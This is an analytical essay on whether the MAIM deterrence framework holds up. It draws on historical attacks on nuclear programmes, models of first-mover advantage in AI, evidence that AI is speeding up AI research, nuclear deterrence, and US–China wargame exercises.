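More force has not made Iran more willing to give way. In July 2026, American intelligence analysts judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September, a site at Pickaxe Mountain that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike was causing new alarm, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported.

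The threats have also made the programme harder to monitor, although Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspection. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it would not even discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse information about its programme. A government that expects more bombing has good reason to worry about leaks and misuse, because an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets.

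MAIM's defenders could answer that Iran is refusing inspection after two bombing campaigns, whereas they want inspection in place before anyone attacks. But inspectors were working in Iran before June 2025, and their presence did not prevent the first campaign. The Iranian case supports the forecast that states will use force against a technology they fear, but it gives much less support to the hope that threats of force will produce restraint and openness.

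### When states attack, and how much they delay

Individual cases can mislead because most of the famous ones ended in an attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) therefore collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made a state more likely to do either.

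They found that the perceived threat mattered most. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate. Israel, for example, never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between them. Highly authoritarian countries were also more likely to become targets.

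Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenge the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States were willing to accept substantial consequences when the threat seemed serious enough. This fits Israel's behaviour, but India's is harder to reconcile with it. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but her government called it off at the last minute, partly because officials expected international condemnation.

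The difference may come partly from what the study measures. It counts India as a positive case because India seriously considered an attack, even though it did not carry one out. Combining plans with actual raids is a good way to show what makes governments consider force, but it could miss the risks that stop them at the last moment. That moment matters most for MAIM, because the builder has to believe that its rival will go through with the attack.

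*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear programmes work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were.

This does not mean that war itself makes sabotage less effective, because attackers may choose their targets differently in peacetime. They can wait for a target worth hitting, and Iraq and Syria each had one that mattered far more than the rest. In wartime, commanders often bomb whatever they can reach. With only 16 attacks, very few in peacetime, it is hard to separate the effect of peace from the effect of choosing an easy target.

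Repeated attacks on a single bottleneck can still add up. During the Second World War, the Allies believed that Germany's nuclear programme depended on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. But when Germany tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. Because the Allies were already at war with Germany, they could keep attacking without worrying about starting one.

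Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks delayed programmes most when the attacker struck well before the danger was imminent. But early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law and the most likely to provoke condemnation. Choosing between an early and a late red line for AI involves the same trade-off.

Across these studies, fear, which reflects the stakes, largely explains which states consider an attack. Vulnerability, meaning the number of important facilities and what the attacker knows about them, largely explains how much an attack achieves. Vulnerability probably affects the decision too, since weak states rarely plan raids they could not carry out, but vulnerable programmes have usually been safe when no enemy feared them.

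This evidence does not measure successful deterrence very well, because a government that never started a nuclear programme for fear of attack would not appear in either study. North Korea in 1994 comes closest to a visible success. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's programme, and the crisis ended in a negotiated freeze. But North Korea received benefits as well as threats. The freeze did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

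### Nuclear-armed rivals

Most of the targets in this record were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers are nuclear-armed, and the United States, the most likely target for a worried rival, is also a democracy. Fuhrmann notes that all strikes on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons targeted non-democracies. The finding that fear of retaliation does not deter attackers comes from the same group of countries, so it may not apply to a Chinese attack on the United States or an American attack on China.

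States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities during their border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test. Neither attack took place. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it. Israel probably already had nuclear weapons at the time.

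The comparison may also understate the motive for an attack. A first bomb mainly protects its owner from invasion and coercion, and China did not gain dominance over the United States by building one. If superintelligence let its owner dominate every rival, the shift in power would be much larger than any that Kennedy or Begin faced. AI could therefore give states stronger reasons both to attack and to hold back than nuclear programmes did.

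Under Powell's condition, whether fighting is attractive depends heavily on the expected damage. If a government expects a conflict over AI to stay limited and destroy only 5% of what is at stake, a shift of little more than five percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to make fighting attractive. Even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough if the government expects the conflict to become a nuclear war that destroys half or more.

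## How large is the advantage of being first likely to be?

The first state to build superintelligence might gain far more than any nuclear power ever did, or only a temporary edge over its competitors. The advantage depends on how far ahead its AI is, how long the lead lasts, and whether better AI gives it power over a rival that can still destroy its cities. An enormous lead could last only three months, and even a lead that lasts decades might not make it any safer to invade a nuclear-armed country.

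### From a short lead to a strategic monopoly

People who expect an extreme prize usually start with the intelligence recursion. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how one might work, with a developer building an AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed and running 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Multiplying those numbers gives the labour of a million top researchers. Research would speed up by much less than a millionfold, since the copies would duplicate some of one another's work and compete for the computing power to run experiments. But even a tenfold speed-up would soon put the developer far ahead of any rival without a recursion of its own.

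Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, even if progress were not explosive, a project that used AI to improve AI faster than its rivals might stay ahead for years, or indefinitely.

The leader could then put its AIs to work on weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these could bring two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. Examples of weapons that could give a state this advantage include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that wreck electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a new generation of drones. Nuclear deterrence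 itself would fail under a "strategic monopoly", and every rival's fate would depend on the winner. That would take something like sensors that reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, AI that can locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

A state could gain subnuclear dominance without ever gaining a strategic monopoly. The argument that rivals face "a direct threat" to their survival is much stronger if the prize is a monopoly. But *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the weapons that would create a monopoly as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

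### How a lag in months becomes a gap in ability

A rival is three months behind if its best AI today is as good as the leader's best AI was three months ago. How much this matters depends on how far the leader has advanced since then. If the leader has advanced at a constant pace, the gap in ability is that pace multiplied by the lag. The table gives this gap in months of progress at the pace from before AI sped up the research.

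| Rival's lag | Old pace | Twice the old pace | Ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 60 |

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in ability when AI improves faster. A rival six months behind has half the leader's ability at a task if that ability doubles every six months, but only an eighth if it doubles every two months.

A wide gap may not last, however. A rival that follows the same path three months behind will reach the leader's present level in three months. It will stay behind while the leader is progressing quickly, but will catch up within three months once the leader's progress levels off. To make its advantage permanent, the leader has to lengthen the three-month lag, perhaps by using far more computing power than its rival can get or by sabotaging the rival's project.

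A short lag also limits what the leader can do while it is ahead. In three months it might develop and use a new cyberweapon, but it could hardly build a national missile shield. If both sides' AIs could design such a shield, the rival would have its own design, and probably some ideas for defeating the leader's, long before the leader had finished building.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

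The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

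The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if one includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a weaker guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This suggests that the company thinks there is something others could copy, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the result.

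METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounded, superintelligence would arrive within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the report similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) But the first of many doublings looks the same as a one-time doubling. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, but it based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

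By contrast, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of its models' capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

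Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded less cautious a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be keeping the trend steady by contributing a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed. The laboratory's experience may also have changed between the two statements.

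None of this is yet full recursion, in which AIs do the research alone. Faster AI research also creates a lasting lead only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader more than the rival's AI speeds up the rival. If a Chinese laboratory gets equally useful AI researchers three months after an American one, both accelerate and the lag stays at three months.

### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models, whose weights can be freely downloaded, are Chinese, and the best closed models are American, so the lag between them is a rough measure of how far China is behind the United States. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag looks longer in cybersecurity, where a lead might have the most direct military use. The research group Epoch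 AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field.

These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lead could be longer. A government-backed project that kept its best AI secret could be further ahead than public comparisons show.

When Wildeford and Delaney wrote about MAIM in 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States. If the lag is now three months and progress is twice as fast, the gap in ability is about the same as it was then, six months of progress at the old pace. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, the gap is about four months. The comparison is crude, because the two lags come from different methods and METR's main estimate covers a single company. Still, it doesn't suggest that faster research has so far put the United States too far ahead for China to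 catch up. If progress became ten times as fast, however, even a three-month lag would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace.

### Reasons to expect a smaller lead

Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a rival could steal a model it had failed to develop itself. They thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, though AI might change this by strengthening either attack or defence. Theft would help less during fast recursive self-improvement. If progress were ten times faster than before, a stolen model that took a month to put to use would by then be behind by what used to be ten months of progress. The thief would also still need enough chips to run thousands of copies.

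Mazarr doubts that there will be a single great leap in AI for a country to steal or fear. He expects AI to become superhuman at different times in different fields, so that no advance gives either country an absolute advantage. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complex and unpredictable for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where it does, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products, which could take years. He also thinks superintelligence will probably require new kinds of model and more varied computing systems, which would make progress even more uneven.

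Mazarr's point about factories and validation is stronger than his point about small steps, because many small steps could still open a wide gap if the leader took them all in one year. An uneven advance could also be dangerous if AI were strongest at something with military uses, such as finding flaws in software.

Other writers think that inventing AI matters less than using it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology most widely through their economies, whether or not they led in inventing it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies this view to US competition with China. It criticises national security circles for picturing a sprint towards AGI that somebody will win within a few years, and recommends that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead.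 If this view is right, the first country to build AGI could lose much of its advantage to one that adopted it faster.

The history may be a poor guide, though, because companies were slow to adopt electricity and computers partly because people needed time to reorganise their work and learn new skills. An AI that could do a whole job would require less reorganising and retraining. It would still need chips, power and permission to operate, and organisations would still have to agree on how to use it.

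### When an early lead sustains itself

Even a short lead could last if being ahead helped a country pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report published in February, works out the conditions for this. Its model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and the hardware available to run it.

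Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies, learns and invests. But the gaps also feed one another. Wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI is easier to deploy. Both raise the leader's income, which pays for more hardware. An early lead fades if the closing forces are stronger and grows if the feedback is stronger. Sytsma finds three ways for it to grow:

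- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap in quality widens without any help from the rest of the economy.
- In a development flywheel, deployment and quality keep improving each other.
- In a hardware moat, the leader reinvests its extra income in chips and data centres faster than the follower can.

The flywheel is the easiest to see in numbers. Let f be the rate at which the gap in quality would close by itself, and g the same rate for deployment. Let β be how strongly a lead in deployment widens the gap in quality, and ρ how strongly a lead in quality widens the gap in deployment. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when

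βρ > fg.

Suppose both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, which would halve them in about three and a half years. Then fg is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than fg, so the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than fg, so the lead grows even though each gap would have closed on its own.

When hardware is scarce, reinvestment takes over. Let k be the rate at which the hardware gap closes and μ how strongly extra income adds to the leader's hardware. If investment responds quickly to profits, the condition becomes

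βμ > f(k − μ).

If f and k are both 0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6. If the leader doubles μ to 0.1, β only has to exceed 0.2. A shortage of chips might therefore protect the leader instead of holding it back.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The share was 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment, and 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. The two countries converged in only about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the head start's length. A longer head start made divergence more extreme but hardly more common, so the current lag of a few months does not rule out lasting dominance.

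Sytsma drew his assumptions evenly from deliberately wide ranges because nobody knows the true values. Different ranges would have produced different shares, so these shares are not probabilities. The fact that 96% of the hundredfold gaps involved an intelligence explosion is more informative. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs produced such a gap without an explosion, nearly all of them through the hardware moat. A very large and lasting economic prize therefore depends mostly on whether AI research reinforces itself. METR's evidence is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it.

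The gap also takes years to open. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years for a hundredfold gap after an intelligence explosion, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years by the other routes. A follower could use that time to fight back. In one test, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier worked better in both.

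The model assumes that AI can completely replace human workers, that its owners can deploy it reliably and keep control of it, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. It leaves out allies and other countries. Sytsma also distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce, and leaves open whether one leads to the other.

### Can the leader escape nuclear retaliation?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon uses North Korea to argue that AI will not end nuclear deterrence. The American economy is already much more than 100 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot safely invade. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can threaten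 its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. American superiority has not persuaded the Kim regime to give up its nuclear weapons either.

A leader in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent only with a first strike that destroyed the rival's forces or a nearly perfect defence against whatever survived. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons and the attacker can destroy each one with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% reliability it is about 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The attacker would not know these odds, because nobody can rehearse such an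 attack under real conditions. The rival could also lower the attacker's odds with cheap decoys, or by moving submarines to large inland lakes where the attacker's submarine hunters cannot follow.

Hacking is the more promising route for a leader with superhuman AI, because an attack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, so the failures would not be independent. Fearon replies that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off any network and could isolate it more thoroughly. They could also protect their orders with printed tables of random codes. The effects of even a successful hack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government before the weapons came back into use.

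A missile shield would face similar problems. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, and decoys multiply the number of targets. If a shield did work, a rival could deliver its bombs some other way, perhaps by smuggling them into the leader's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, in response to American missile defence. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that a desperate state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a large stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

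The size of the leader's advantage depends on whether its rival can respond in time. Most of the countermeasures use old technology, so a state could adopt them without advanced AI. The leader would also need years to fill the oceans with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, and fast recursive self-improvement would speed up the design of these systems much more than their construction. But a rival that waited until the leader was ready might be too late, so a government that took the danger seriously would start early. That would reduce the leader's chance of a monopoly before it had built any of these systems.

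Two of the countermeasures Goldstein and Salib mention would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war. One is giving more officers the authority to launch, and the other is using "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps stopping them. Advanced AI could therefore make such a war more likely without giving anyone a strategic monopoly.

Fearon allows one large exception. If AI could control the minds of generals or whole populations, he doubts that anything could be done about it. He considers this fanciful, and objects to debates in which one side may give AI any power that physics permits. He also argues that racing for such powers would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. His objection to such debates is fair, but he can answer only the threats that somebody has thought of, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns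 of weapons that nobody can foresee today. His argument therefore makes a strategic monopoly look unlikely but cannot rule one out.

### What a leader could gain without a monopoly

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, a leader in AI can still gain a lot. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. China would presumably care more about its own survival than the United States would care about conquering it, so an American lead in AI would not make conquest safe. But China might have to give way in a dispute that mattered less to it.

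Goldstein and Salib expect the country leading in AI to do best in wars that don't threaten its rival's survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to use them. A country with far better AI might start or join such wars freely and win them. They argue that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

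Fearon is more doubtful about the leader's prospects even in conventional war. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more, because an attacking army has to cross open ground. Fear of hidden flaws in one's own computers might also discourage complicated offensives. But he accepts that AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks that if only one side could find every enemy intrusion while shutting down the enemy's communications, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a while. A six-month lag in cybersecurity would matter most in that kind of war.

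Subnuclear dominance is therefore a much more plausible prize than a strategic monopoly. It would still require a lead long enough to produce weapons and train forces to use them, or a cyberattack effective enough to make up for a short lead. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally would be the most exposed, since the leading country could threaten their survival without risking its own. A nuclear-armed loser could expect to keep its territory, and probably its government, but lose influence almost everywhere else.

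## What do governments and exercise players believe about the prize?

A government can fear an AI-enabled attack that its rival could never carry out. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is approaching, or on what it will do, than on what leaders believe about both. In an extreme case described by the collection's editors, a nuclear-armed state might launch a preventive attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it in a first strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Fearon's reasons for doubting a strategic monopoly would prevent such an attack only if the frightened government knew of them and agreed.

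### Fear of an advantage that may not exist

Mueller thinks the AI race would cause a war only if some government had a new motive for using force, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and then decided that force was a good idea despite the risks. Beliefs about AI affect both the motive and the decision. Mueller sees no reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in others, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Leaders usually avoid wars they know to be very risky, but desperation can overcome that caution, as it did in Japan in 1941. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race decisively might feel similarly desperate.

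In a footnote, Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates expect it to provide:

- military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against;
- defences that protect its owner even from a large nuclear strike;
- economic growth fast enough to change the international balance of power;
- tools for controlling information that could manipulate a rival's political system.

A government might be frightened if it believed in even one of these. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, might fear the last one as much as it feared an American missile shield, and arguments about submarines and decoys would not reassure it.

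Fearon doubts that even a leader who thought a disarming first strike could work would plan one outside a crisis, since few political gains would justify the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. But a government needs far less confidence of success to sabotage a data centre by hacking it than to attack a nuclear arsenal, because a failed hack is unlikely to lead to the destruction of one of its cities.

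China might also believe that AGI will be very powerful but still perceive the prize as small, and so see little reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States build AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology itself. Sabotage would then be counterproductive because it would delay the research that China planned to copy, and espionage would matter more. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use a private company's AGI.

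### Is uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long and confusing period before AGI arrives. Governments in this "pre-AGI zone" do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. She draws on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others feel less safe. If the others cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst and arm in response, and some may decide it is safer to strike early. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

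AI progress is harder to judge from outside than a nuclear arsenal because there are no missiles to count. Much of it is in data, private code and computing clusters, and commercial developers are making most of it on their own timetables. Kreps concludes that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than moving slowly, provided governments can track one another's progress through published test results, computing power in use and similar signs. AGI might then help them avoid mistakes by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

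Her proposal depends on rivals being open about their progress, which they may refuse to do. She accepts that a state could be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival doesn't, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is more accurate than hers, the confusing period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it. Brundage thinks moving fast is itself dangerous, because companies and countries are then tempted to neglect safety and security.

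Uncertainty can also make states more cautious. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, expect that a country with a temporary lead will not know how large that lead is or how long it will last, and so will have less incentive to try anything dramatic. The leader's caution could coexist with Kreps's main concern, that a frightened rival might misread the leader.

In the earlier model, learning the true size of the prize might not help. With the original costs and p at 0.8, the rival attacks if the prize is above 25, and the leader bids despite the threat if it is above 100. Suppose both governments think there is a 10% chance that the prize is 500 and a 90% chance that it is 10. Their expected prize is 59, so the threat of sabotage deters the leader. If they then discover that the prize is 10, the rival will tolerate a bid, and little harm is done. If they discover that it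 is 500, the leader is no longer deterred, so it bids and the rival attacks. The example leaves out Kreps's main concern, that the rival will mistake a harmless project for a bid.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to think a decisive moment was near. He said American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to his summary, most reports on Chinese official thinking agreed that Chinese experts did not yet see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. These experts regarded the competition as gradual and thought that applying AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. They also expected freely available models to win China influence around the world, even if less powerful than American ones.

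China's behaviour is consistent with this. Its developers have released the weights of their best public models, which would be odd if the government thought a small lead in AI would soon decide who ruled the world. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be working on other designs when an American superintelligence takes it by surprise.

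A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, accepts that AI has major military and geopolitical implications and that no major power wants to fall behind. It also describes dangers that cross borders, such as AI-enabled cyber operations and biological research, and recommends that the two governments discuss AI safety at a high level. The commentary treats the stakes as large but doesn't suggest that one country is about to win everything. However, a university centre's public commentary is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping hears in private.

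American views look more divided. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, yet, as Kreps points out, the plan endorses open-weight and open-source models. A government that expected the next few models to confer mastery would be unlikely to encourage companies to give them away. But the United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which shows that it values its lead. In 2025, RAND recommended a "diffusion marathon", arguing against American strategists who expected a finish line. Hendrycks and Khoja also report that many analysts in the American national security establishment know the arguments for MAIM.

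Each side can also misjudge what the other believes. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Xi gave a speech casting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and interprets this as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. But a country could want to lead a global order by writing the rules and selling the most widely used products, without expecting superintelligence. An American official who reads the speech as a bid for dominance may be assuming that Beijing expects superintelligence, a belief that is more common in Washington.

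Mazarr's description therefore fits the public evidence fairly well, better for China than for the United States. But that evidence could mislead, because a government that was secretly alarmed might say nothing in order to protect its spies or its own project, and a government that wanted to attack might hold back for fear of retaliation. Beliefs may also have changed since Mazarr wrote. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, though talks could reflect either fear of a decisive loss or only the ordinary wish to manage a new technology. Two months later, METR published its evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic.

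Delaney's figure of 70% for Chinese fear is compatible with Mazarr's account, which describes what Chinese experts thought at the time, not how they would see an American superintelligence. Delaney thinks China's awareness will grow greatly as AI becomes more capable, but warns that its establishment may find talk of total dominance hard to take seriously. Good espionage would not remove that difficulty, because China could learn from stolen documents how far an American project has got, but not how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

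### Players who expected a first-mover advantage

Exercises offer another kind of evidence, since they can put officials in a crisis that has not happened yet. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After AGI" series. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency* describes how players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security, and how RAND repeats the same scenario with different people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and technical experts.

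In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe their six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to MAIM. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players recommend a course of action to the president.

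Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI development at the risk of destabilising relations with China. The response they wanted would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If real officials reacted the same way, belief in a large prize would make a government more willing to act and leave fewer people who could tell it that it was making a mistake.

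The reasoning behind MAIM is that fear of a rival's project leads a state to attack it, but in the exercise this fear also led players to plan for a faster race. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. When they discussed what was slowing American companies down, players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

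Players who emphasised the safety risks leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some of the American advantage. This suggests that the fear of losing control and the fear of losing the race may lead governments to different policies. That fits poorly with MAIM, in which loss of control is one of the two reasons a rival would sabotage a project. MAIM's defenders could reply that such an understanding would need a threat behind it, which sabotage could supply, but the players' first thought was to seek an agreement.

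The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. They had to judge whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Those playing the country's most senior security officials did not feel they had enough information to determine the size of the prize.

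In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, players act as rival governments and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Abecassis observed that sabotage in such games causes only delay, but this result is about why players attack. It supports the forecast that a losing state may turn to force, although "sometimes" leaves open how often losing governments instead accepted defeat or tried to catch up.

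### What such games can and cannot show

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's series of exercises, says the goal is preparedness: finding out what decisions and plans a government might need. RAND doesn't present the exercises as forecasts. Girven also values the record of how people argue and hesitate when they are deeply uncertain. Running the same scenario repeatedly helps with this, because an argument that comes up in several groups is less likely to be peculiar to one player.

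The link between belief and aggression in Two Moonshots is harder to interpret because RAND did not assign some players to believe in a first-mover advantage and others to doubt it. Players who already favoured a hard line on China might have been quicker to believe that AGI would be decisive, so the belief may have justified the policy rather than caused it. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different intelligence estimates of how long a lead would last. The scenario also fixes much of what real governments would dispute, since players must respond to a Chinese crash programme even if they doubt China would start one.

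The players also risk nothing. A real official who recommended attacking Chinese data centres would have to consider retaliation against cities, and that pressure might make the official more cautious or less careful. The exercise in Two Moonshots is about what Americans would do, so it provides little evidence on whether Beijing would fear an American project enough to sabotage it.

Exercise designers have represented China in several ways. *Red Kraken* describes a CSIS exercise, set in the summer of 2027, in which members of two congressional committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent may imitate how China has used hacking, but records of those operations don't show how Chinese leaders would value superintelligence.

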